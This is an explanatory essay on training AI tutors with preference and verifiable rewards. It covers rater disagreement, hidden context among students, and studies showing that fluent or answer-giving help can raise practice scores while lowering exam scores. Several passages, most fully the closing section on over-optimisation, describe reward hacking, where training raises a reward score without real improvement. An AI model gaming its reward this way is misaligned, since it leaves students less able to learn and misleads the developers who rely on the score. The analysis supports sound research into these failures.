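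Written principles could help a tutor because a developer can use them to tell the judge to prefer a hint when a student has shown some work, which is cheaper than retraining thousands of raters. But the judge, like a human rater, can base its decision only on the text of the reply.

The other addition, which Lambert and others call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a short program that checks the answer. In Lambert's example, the task is to add all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes its final answer in a marked place, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 if it isn't. For computer code, the program runs a set of tests.

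DeepSeek trained the first version of R1 using only rewards assigned by fixed rules, with correct answers and correct formatting weighted equally. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises without real improvement. Checkable rewards can still reduce the variety of outputs. In experiments with very small models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that at β = 0.02 almost every output was valid, but the policy had collapsed onto a few of them. Lambert notes that many developers nevertheless switch off the KL penalty for reasoning training.

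DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with both kinds of reward. The last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. During this stage the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which replies people would prefer, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Earlier stages had already covered mathematics thoroughly, which may explain part of the difference, but the result fits Lambert's view that preference training mostly shapes the style of replies.

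By 2026, several laboratories had begun to train separate specialist models and then combine them. Each specialist gets its own examples and reinforcement learning. A single final model then writes replies and learns from all the specialists' corrections. Lambert lists nine specialists for Kimi K3, and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A laboratory could train a specialist in teaching this way, but it would still need a reward for teaching.

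### Why a program cannot check a teaching response

For the equation 2(x + 3) = 14, a program can look for the final answer and compare it with 4. Reply A gets a reward of 1. Reply C gets 0 because it accepts 5.5, and Reply B gets 0 because a guiding question contains no final answer. If these three replies formed a GRPO group, A would have an advantage of 1.41, and B and C would both have −0.71. The checker gives the same reward for asking a good question as for confirming a mistake, and training on it would push the model towards giving solutions.

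A developer could write a different checker, since a program can easily detect whether a reply gives away x = 4 or whether its arithmetic is right. But a useless question would pass both tests, as would a question about the wrong line of the student's work. Lambert contrasts the prime-number problem with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, which has no definitive answer and requires someone to judge clarity and completeness. An explanation for a particular student is even harder to judge, because the same words may help one student and confuse another.

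A program can often check the result of teaching. If the student later solves 3(x − 2) = 15 alone, for example, it can confirm that x = 7. But this evidence comes after the reply, and the student may also have asked a friend or read the textbook. It is also scarce, whereas DeepSeek's first run scored more than five million replies. GRPO also needs several replies to the same prompt from the same starting point, and a student who has just learned the rule about brackets from one reply cannot unlearn it before trying the next.

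Shapira and colleagues point out that when a checker favours bad replies, someone has specified it wrongly and can correct it, but a preference-based reward that favours them may accurately record what raters chose. If raters preferred reply A to reply B, a reward model that scores A higher has predicted their preference correctly, even if B would have taught the student more.

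## What happens when raters disagree about good teaching

Ignoring the 30% of raters who preferred the guiding question to the full solution does little harm if they were careless, but research suggests that most disagreement among raters has other causes.

### How often raters disagree, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair of replies. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and in 39% of the pairs they disagreed about which reply was better. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, the figure was 24%. These counts leave out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Kappa (κ), which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. NVIDIA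 had removed the most disputed pairs from the public version of HelpSteer2, so developers who trained on it saw less disagreement than the raters had actually shown.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted why the raters disagreed. The table lists the main causes they found, except for disputes about when and how a model should refuse a request. Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes.

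| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (κ just under 0.6), so the share attributed to each cause is approximate. Technical level caused a small share of the disagreements here, but it probably causes a larger share in tutoring. In one example, a user asked for an explanation of "Schrödinger's cat", a term they had overheard. One reply brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and the other stayed simpler. Which reply is better depends on what the user already knows, which the raters had to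 guess.

Some disagreement between raters is just carelessness. For *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) hired educators through the recruitment site Prolific to compare 200 tutoring dialogues. Agreement was below κ = 0.2, and only 42% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the disagreement reflected real differences of opinion, so they ran a smaller study with four carefully chosen teachers.

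Careful raters can also disagree because the instructions are unclear. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that people who read the same instructions differently may judge by different standards without anyone noticing.

Fatigue could be harder to detect, because it may push many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a hypothetical case in which strain affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply. An even split would become 53 to 47, and hiring more raters under the same conditions would not correct it. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would turn that small lead into odds of about 3.3 to 1. The paper proposes an audit and reports no measurements. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from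 content moderation, and the suspected bias is towards emotionally validating replies. A tired rater of tutoring might instead favour whichever reply looks finished, but nobody has tested this.

### One score for two groups of students

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and a serious loss for students who need the money.

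The same thing can happen with the equation 2(x + 3) = 14. Suppose that for 70% of students, getting the full solution instead of the guiding question adds 1 point to a later test score, while for the other 30% it costs 10 points. Suppose also that the raters know this and each votes on behalf of one student. The full solution wins by 70 to 30, and the reward model gives it a lead of 0.85. Yet the average effect of giving it to everyone is

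$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3 \text{ points}.$$

If the 30% lost only 1 point, the average effect would be +0.4, and if they lost 100, it would be −29.3. The votes and scores would be the same in all three cases, and more raters would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by their average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct under some conditions, such as when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every reply. That condition fails here because the full solution affects the two groups very differently, while the question serves as the fixed point of comparison.

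If developers compare all pairs of replies equally often, the reward model ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average share of votes against the alternatives. The winner therefore depends partly on which other replies the developer included. Suppose raters compare a full solution, a guiding question and a vague hint, "Check your second line." Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% don't want the solution given away, so they rank the question first, the hint second and the solution last. The solution wins 60% of the votes against each alternative. The question wins only 40% against the solution but 100% against the hint, for an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score even though most raters prefer the solution to it. Without the hint, the solution would come first.

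Raters can exploit this rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer the vague hint to the guiding question, the question's average would fall to 40% and the solution would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who care about the trained model's behaviour have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

A tutor could avoid guessing by asking the student, "Have you seen brackets like this before?" But automatic evaluation may penalize a model for asking. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies in place of a person, gave requests for clarification an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several possible meanings. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

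### How far raters of tutor replies agree

Raters can agree well about which teaching move a tutor's reply makes. To check the automatic judges for *PIVOT* (2026), a method of steering AI tutors, two people labelled the move in each of 160 replies, and their agreement was above κ = 0.88.

Agreement is lower when raters judge how well the tutor did something. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a reply to a student's mistake into eight features, including whether it locates the mistake, reveals the answer and makes the next step clear. Two people independently rated 40 mathematics dialogues, with average agreement of κ = 0.71. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict four of these features automatically. The six organisers each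 rated the same 83 replies and reached κ = 0.64, then discussed their differences before rating the rest.

These figures measure agreement among four people with postgraduate degrees in computer science, not among expert teachers. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they wanted raters who could judge as a student or other user might. They also note that their ratings of single replies do not measure what students learn.

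To choose the better of two replies, raters must weigh such features against each other. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, had four raters with degrees in computer science or language processing compare 86 pairs. When the feature ratings put one reply clearly ahead, all four raters agreed every time. On the 64 closer pairs, agreement fell to κ = 0.62. In one dialogue, a student had answered 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. The reply with the higher feature total explained that multiplication comes before addition, but the raters preferred one that only praised the attempt and asked what the student's first step had been.

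Experienced tutors also disagree, although averaging their scores can hide it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), experienced mathematics tutors scored replies to students' mistakes from 0 to 10. The average of six tutors' scores had a reliability of 0.81 on one set of replies and 0.77 on another, where 1 is perfect. By the standard conversion, a single tutor's scores have a reliability of only about 0.4. The single-tutor figure matters because many preference datasets have one rater per pair.

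In *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025), ten experts rated a spelling tutor. They all gave the same rating to its reasoning about a student's error in 75% of cases, but agreed on what it did next in only 27%. The paper says this is because there are several sound ways to teach the same thing. That is plausible, but nearly all the ratings of the reasoning were close to the maximum, which makes agreement more likely.

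Students and teachers may not value the same replies. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated automated comments on English learners' essays. Their ratings averaged 4.12 for comments that students had liked and 3.83 for comments that students had disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant. The teachers also agreed little with each other on most criteria, so the result does not settle whether students and teachers value different comments. Parents and schools have preferences too. A parent may want the homework finished before bedtime, while the school may forbid tutors from solving graded exercises.

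### When the right reply depends on the student

Some disagreements about teaching have a known explanation. Beginners usually learn more from studying worked examples, which show every step of a solution, than from trying to solve problems themselves. Students who already know the subject well usually learn more from solving the problems. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, and *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* describes prior knowledge as probably the best-supported influence on whether worked examples help. A recent meta-analysis of this evidence drew on 60 studies and 176 measured effects, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*.

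The usual explanation is that a worked example saves a beginner from searching for a method without guidance. A practised student already knows the method, so the steps are redundant and reading them takes up attention. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reports a similar pattern for reading. Readers who knew little about a topic understood a more elaborate text better, while those who knew enough understood a less elaborate one better.

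The full solution to the equation resembles a worked example, which may suit a student who has never expanded a bracket. The guiding question may suit one who has solved thirty such equations and slipped. Both students could write 2x + 3 = 14, so two good teachers may disagree about the best reply only because they imagine different students. A tutor can sometimes satisfy both teachers by solving a different equation in full, such as 3(x + 1) = 12, and leaving the original to the student. The beginner then gets a worked example without being given the answer to the original.

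*Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* explains that the effect appears mainly in subjects where problems follow rules, such as algebra. Some research has found that examples help both beginners and advanced learners in legal and clinical reasoning, possibly because these skills take longer to master. A tutor that learned to withhold examples from advanced algebra students could therefore be wrong to do the same in a law course.

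### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows both the appeal and the difficulty of doing this. They used comparisons from Anthropic in which raters had chosen the more helpful reply in one half of the data and the less harmful reply in the other. They then tested how well each reward model predicted which reply raters found more helpful, and whether it scored a safe reply higher when a prompt tried to trick the assistant into a harmful one.

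| Reward model | Correct on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Trained on both together | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and a cautious rule | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Each separate model applies its own standard well but is useless or dangerous when judged by the other. Developers would have to know which group each comparison belongs to and which model to use for a new prompt. In tutoring, raters would need to record whether they had a beginner in mind, and the tutor would need to find out whether the student was a beginner.

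The last row of the table comes from distributional preference learning, which does not need these labels. The reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree. Developers can rank replies by the low end of the range, which lowers the rank of replies that some raters would score very badly. This roughly halved the preference for harmful replies but slightly reduced accuracy.

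The results are more modest for everyday disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested how often reward models could tell a pair of responses that raters strongly disputed from one they agreed on. Ordinary reward models were right 40% to 49% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models were right 58% to 65% of the time and predicted raters' choices about as accurately as ordinary models. When they trained a model with the loss function proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, it predicted those choices with 53% to 57% accuracy, compared with 64% to 68% for ordinary models.

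A range of scores could show a developer that the full solution divides raters. But if the data contain only wins and losses, the range cannot show whether the 30% lose 1 point or 10. Zhang and colleagues' models had slightly more information, because their raters also recorded how strongly they preferred a reply or scored each one.

Personalisation aims to give each student a suitable reply. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two small add-ons to one language model. One explains and demonstrates, and the other asks questions and leaves the reasoning to the student. A separate program reads the dialogue after each student turn and chooses between them. A language model judged that this matched simulated students' preferences better than a fixed style did. Rooein and colleagues chose teaching strategies by personality,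 and their four expert teachers preferred the resulting dialogues to those of simpler tutors. They also used simulated students, and neither project measured learning.

Personalisation also has to be accurate. In the example with gains of 1 and losses of 10, a tutor that always matched the reply to the student would do 0.7 points better on average than one that always asked the guiding question. If the matching tutor misjudged a share $e$ of each group, its advantage would be $0.7 - 3.7e$, so it would do worse than the other tutor above an error rate of about 19%.

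Developers could also change the voting rule. But with only two replies and a 70-to-30 vote, any rule that treats all voters equally and lets the majority decide picks the full solution. A rule that protects the worst-off group would pick the guiding question, since that group then loses nothing. It would still pick the guiding question if the full solution harmed only 1% of students by a tenth of a point each, even though everyone else would be worse off. Applying such a rule also requires comparing the size of one group's loss with another's gain, which votes do not show. Google's LearnLM tutoring models avoid the vote by following instructions from the teacher or developer.

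### Disagreements that evidence can settle

Raters can reasonably settle matters of taste by vote, such as whether a reply should have a warm or a neutral tone. But when teachers disagree about which reply will help a beginner solve the next equation, they are making predictions, and experiments can show which ones are wrong. A vote between worked examples and practice problems would have picked one for all students, whereas research on the expertise reversal effect found that the better choice depends on what the student already knows.

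Training data can lock in such an answer too early. *MathTutorBench* (2025) uses preference pairs built by a rule that ranks a guiding question above a reply containing part of the solution. Raters in Petukhova and Kochmar's work also favoured hints, but preferred the solution when the conversation showed that hints had failed. Research on worked examples gives a reason to doubt any rule that ignores what the student already knows.

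Expert opinion may substitute well for evidence in some subjects and poorly in others. *StudentBench* (2026) compares experts' rankings of 12 AI tutors' practice problems with how often students disputed what the tutors gave them. In quantitative work, the tutors that experts ranked higher had clearly fewer disputes (a correlation of 0.71). In verbal work the correlation was 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few tutors. Disputes also only suggest that a problem is faulty, and a student may learn little even from a problem that nobody disputes.

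Gathering direct evidence of learning takes more work than collecting raters' votes. Suppose half of students can solve 3(x − 2) = 15 alone after seeing the full solution, and 60% can after the guiding question. A trial would need roughly 390 students per reply for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing beginners and practised students separately would double that number, and the trial would still compare only one pair of replies.

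Some disagreements would remain even with evidence about learning. If a tutor could not tell the two groups apart, someone would have to decide whether a 10-point loss for 30% of students outweighs a 1-point gain for the rest. They could average the points, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving great weight to a minority's extreme preferences can also be dangerous. A test score also cannot show whether a tired student should be allowed to finish the exercise and go to bed.

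## Why a preferred reply may not be the one that teaches

Raters can all agree about a tutor's reply and still be wrong about what a student will learn from it, because they judge the reply before the learning happens.

### What the rater cannot see

A problem is partially observable when the person deciding sees only part of what determines the outcome. Write $G(x, y, s)$ for the learning gain from reply $y$ to message $x$. Here $s$ stands for everything else that matters, such as what the student already knows, whether they try to answer the tutor's question, and what they do the next day. A rater sees $x$ and $y$ but not $s$. The same reply can teach a beginner and a practised student different amounts, so no function of $x$ and $y$ alone can give the right gain for both. The best a rater can offer is an average over the students who might have sent that message:

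$$g(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(x, y, s) \mid x, y\big].$$

A real rater's estimate also contains an error, $b$. A comparison between the full solution (A) and the guiding question (B) therefore depends on

$$\big[g(A) - g(B)\big] + \big[b(A) - b(B)\big].$$

A rater who makes the same error about both replies still ranks them correctly. Suppose 50% of students could solve the next equation alone after reply A, a clear explanation, and 60% could after reply B, a question. A rater who overestimates both figures by 10 points still picks B. But a rater who overestimates A by 20 points and B by 5 expects 70% and 65%, and picks A. Adding more raters doesn't remove an error they all share, so it matters whether people's errors about learning favour one kind of teaching over another.

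### Learning more and feeling it less

The best-known evidence of such an error comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), a study of introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two class meetings. In the active class, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. In the passive class, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and filled in the answers. Both classes used the same slides, handouts and solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second topic, so all 149 students experienced both. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the slides.

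Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class, enough to move an average student past about two-thirds of the students who had heard the lecture. Yet they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class. They were also more likely after the lecture to say they wanted all their physics classes taught that way.

The researchers attribute much of this to fluency, or how smoothly the teaching runs. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed. Students who rated the instructor as effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organised and smooth, also felt they had learned more. After the researchers accounted for this rating, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Students who knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately.

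Reply A has the same kind of fluency. It shows every step from the bracket to x = 4, whereas Reply B stops and leaves the student with work to do. But the experiment gives Reply B only limited support, because the active class also got the full solution after trying each problem. The result favours asking first and explaining afterwards, and a rater who compares single replies cannot choose that sequence. The test also came straight after the class, so it did not measure what students remembered later.

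Other studies disagree about how general the error is. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in active classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based ones. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. The paper suggests that students at that stage may judge their learning better, which would fit the Harvard result for stronger students. Attitudes can also change. Deslauriers and colleagues describe a course that began with a 20-minute talk about misleading fluency. By the end of the semester, over 65% of its students reported a better opinion of active learning, though some might have changed their minds without the talk.

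Language teachers face a similar trade-off between comfort and clarity. If a learner says "She go to work", a teacher can point out the error or reply, "Yes, she goes to work." *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 adult learners of English were more emotionally engaged when an AI system rephrased their sentences than when it corrected them openly. The paper cites earlier research showing that learners sometimes miss the correction in a rephrased sentence or take it for agreement. The experiment measured engagement, so it cannot show which method taught more English.

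### Student ratings and desirable difficulties

For decades, universities have asked students to rate their teachers, and according to *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, they use the results to decide on hiring, promotion and pay. The strongest tests of these ratings come from courses taught in several parallel sections, where researchers can compare each section's average rating with its average achievement. An early meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43. In 2017 Uttl, White and Gonzalez reanalysed that work along with newer studies, 97 in total, and found no significant correlation. *Student evaluations of teaching* attributes the earlier result to bias from small studies and other flaws in method.

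Some judgements of teaching are still useful. The sections of one course usually have competent teachers, and differences between them may be too small for students to detect. But a rater can see that Reply C, which praises a wrong answer, is worse than the other two. The student ratings are a reason to doubt choices between replies that both look reasonable, like A and B.

The result also depends on when researchers measure learning. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviews studies that measured it twice. Students of the highest-rated teachers did best on tests at the end of the course, but students of lower-rated teachers did better in later, related courses. Kornell and Hausman speculate that some teachers make a course harder in productive ways, which lowers their ratings but helps students retain more.

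The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow a student down during practice but improve retention. Common examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different types of problem, and recalling a rule from memory instead of rereading it. Reply B may be a desirable difficulty if it makes the student recall what a number in front of a bracket does, but a difficulty is desirable only if the student can overcome it.

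Desirable difficulties make the rater's problem worse. Even someone who watches the whole practice session can misjudge which student is learning more, because that student may work slowly and make more mistakes.

### When help raises practice scores and lowers exam scores

AI assistance can have the opposite effect to a desirable difficulty, improving practice while the student retains less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their textbook and notes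 alone, with a plain chatbot, or with one that had guardrails. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts. The plain chatbot's prompt was to tutor the student through the problem and carefully follow the student's instructions. The guarded chatbot's prompt was to give hints and never the full solution. This second prompt also included the correct answer and a list of mistakes that teachers expected. The scores below are out of 100, and those for the chatbot groups are the textbook group's averages plus the estimated effects.

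| How students practised | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with a textbook, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded chatbot, whose prompt prevented most of this harm, raised practice scores by 127% and had an effect on exam scores that was indistinguishable from zero.

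The likely cause is that students copied the chatbot's answers. The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues asked it this repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems, as one would expect if students had copied the reasoning without absorbing it. Today's models make far fewer such errors, which would raise practice scores but would not give students who copy any more reason to think.

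Students in both chatbot groups were too optimistic about how they had done compared with students who had no chatbot. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded one thought they had done better on the exam. Ranking the two chatbots by these beliefs still correctly puts the guarded one ahead.

A second experiment had a similar result for the plain chatbot and a better one for a chatbot prompted to guide students. Li, Liu and Ye describe it in a January 2026 working paper, *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, and the figures here come from a review of that paper, *The Answer Machine*. The trial involved 583 students in 12 analytics courses. Students with a standard chatbot scored 7.14 points higher in practice than those who could use only a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam. A third group used the same model with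 a prompt of about 200 words instructing it to break problems down, supply background knowledge and withhold the final answer. That group scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group.

Students who used the guided chatbot spent 49% more time on each problem. Extra practice time was associated with higher exam scores for these students, but not for users of the standard chatbot. The guided chatbot helped most when students already knew the course material, much as the research on worked examples would predict.

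Larger studies outside the laboratory suggest the damage can take a long time to appear. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, comparing students who started using AI at different times. Homework scores rose 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. The students chose when to start using AI, so some other change in their lives could explain part of the difference.

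According to FutureEd, an education think tank, a 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues found that students answered about 80% of certain mathematical word problems correctly on supervised tests before ChatGPT, and about 60% afterwards. Unsupervised scores on these problems rose. Supervised scores did not fall on graphing problems, which were harder to hand over to a chatbot, and this is evidence against a general decline in mathematics.

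These studies show that a reply can give students just what they asked for and improve their current work, yet leave them less able to do the next problem. A reward based on the request and the reply will tend to count such a reply as a success. However, none of the studies isolates the effect of preference training. In both experiments, the same model produced the harmful and the harmless replies, and only the prompt differed.

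### Students who learned more with an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI and had an ordinary ChatGPT account open on each computer. Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test they took without help straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that estimate is less certain (p = 0.068). Leaving out students who admitted breaking the rules of the first test reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules of the second. Contractor and Reyes also compared 14 other studies, in which the average effect of AI on learning was also positive, at 0.19.

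The results probably differ from those of the Turkish trial because students asked for different things. Copying an answer was enough to score well on the Turkish practice problems. The undergraduates had to understand an unfamiliar subject, and according to their chat logs, 56% of those allowed AI used it to explain concepts. Among the students who used it, 9% had it do the work for them. Their essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Students who used AI only to work alongside them kept most of their gain on the test. Students chose how to use AI, though, so the stronger or keener ones may have chosen better.

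As at Harvard, students' sense of how much they had learned was a poor guide, though it failed in a different way. Students with and without AI rated their own knowledge almost equally, even though those with AI had learned more. Those allowed AI also enjoyed the task 11% more, so here the more enjoyable option was also the one that taught more. In a comparison of two classes at UMass Amherst, with 29 and 28 students, the class that could use AI was more satisfied but did no better or worse on exams. These results suggest that developers can infer little from students' satisfaction about whether they learned more or less.

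### What students say they want and what they choose

Most students say they want hints from a tutor rather than answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 students at three Chinese secondary schools what an AI tutor should do when they are stuck on a mathematics problem. Only 3.0% wanted to be told the answer, while 65.6% wanted hints so they could keep thinking, 17.5% wanted more time, and 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand. 54.9% wrote in their own words that a tutor should never give the answer directly. Just over half favoured small hints first, with stronger help if those failed.

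If raters answered like these students, preference training would favour Reply B. But the survey recorded stated preferences, which economists distinguish from the revealed preferences that people show through their choices. The students were not stuck on anything when they answered, and their teachers had passed on the invitation, which may have encouraged responsible answers even though the survey was anonymous. The Turkish students were working on a problem with a grade at stake, and they most often asked for the answer.

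These were different students in different countries, but Li, Liu and Ye observed both kinds of preference in the same people. According to *The Answer Machine*, their students rated the guided chatbot as more useful and more valuable for learning, but then used the standard one 12.9% more. Reports of past behaviour are not fully reliable either. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 17% of the students who were allowed to use AI said they had used it to draft text, but the logs showed that 29% had.

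A developer who trained a tutor on questionnaires would therefore get a different tutor from one who trained it on clicks or hours of use. Economists often trust revealed preferences more than stated ones, because people have to give something up to make a choice but not to state an opinion. In teaching, there is a good case for trusting them less. When a student asks for the answer at eleven at night, the request mainly reflects how late it is. The same student may sincerely prefer hints in general, and could without contradiction want a tutor to keep giving hints even when they are tired and ask for the answer. But a tutor that always overrides such requests will sometimes refuse a student who understands the method and only wants to check a result.

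### Asking raters a better question

Some of the gap comes from the question raters answer. In borderline cases, OpenAI's raters chose the reply they would rather receive themselves, and Reply A is a reasonable choice by that standard. A tutor's developer could instead ask, "After which reply is this student more likely to solve 3(x − 2) = 15 alone?" This would change the vote of any rater who already believed that B taught more but chose A because it was complete.

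It would not correct raters who are mistaken about learning. The Harvard students still favoured the lecture when asked directly how much they had learned. Asking students about their understanding can also measure little more than their confidence. In *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), 245 high school students listened to recorded lessons, some narrated by one synthetic voice and some presented as a conversation between an expert and a novice. Students reported more confidence in their understanding after the conversation, but nine of the twelve outcomes showed no difference between the formats. Students reported all twelve outcomes themselves, so the study cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified.

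More concrete questions may work better. Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI access had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had been allowed it. Students who had been allowed AI gave an average estimate close to the measured effect, even though their ratings of their own knowledge showed no gain. Students who had not been allowed AI overestimated the effect. A rater reading a stranger's conversation lacks the experience that the more accurate group had of using the tool and taking the tests.

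Developers could also show raters more, such as the student's earlier work or what the student wrote next. But raters could easily read too much into a student's progress during practice. With the guarded chatbot, the Turkish students more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam, so a rater who had watched them solve the practice problems would probably have expected too much of them on the exam.

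Even a well-chosen question to raters produces a single ranking. Suppose the new wording changes a 70% majority for the full solution into a 60% majority for the guiding question (B). The reward for B is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the reference model from the earlier example and β = 0.2, the ideal policy would ask the guiding question about 93% of the time, whether or not the student had ever seen a bracket expanded.

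## How optimisation exploits errors in the reward

A rater who slightly overrates smooth explanations will make a few wrong choices. A policy trained on those choices can do much worse, because training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score well by mistake.

If learning and reward shared one scale, we could split the score of a reply into three parts:

$$r(x, y) = g(x, y) + b(x, y) + e(x, y).$$

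As before, $g$ is the average learning gain and $b$ is the raters' error about it, while $e$ is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' judgement. Reward hacking is a rise in $r$ that comes from $b$ or $e$ instead of $g$. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which $r$ keeps rising while what it is meant to represent gets worse. Most research on over-optimisation treats the raters' judgement, $g + b$, as the truth and studies only $e$.

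### Choosing the best of 16 replies

Suppose a tutor writes 16 replies to a student, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the reply's learning value and its polish, which here means anything that raises the score without helping the student. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Learning value has a standard deviation of 1 and polish has a standard deviation of 3, so replies differ much more in polish.

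If the reward model could see learning value directly, the best of 16 would on average be 1.77 above the mean. Because it sees only the sum, the expected learning value of the winner is

$$1.77 \times \frac{1 + 3\rho}{\sqrt{10 + 6\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between learning value and polish. The fraction is the correlation between learning value and the score.

If the two qualities are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and learning value rises by 0.56, less than a third of what direct selection would achieve. Polish rises by about 5. Learning value falls whenever $\rho$ is below −1/3. If $\rho$ is −0.5, perhaps because the smoothest replies leave the student the least to do, learning value falls by 0.33. The table shows how the result changes with the number of replies.

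| How the winner is chosen | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By learning value itself | +1.03 | +1.77 | +3.24 |
| By score, polish independent | +0.33 | +0.56 | +1.02 |
| By score, correlation −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.33 | −0.61 |

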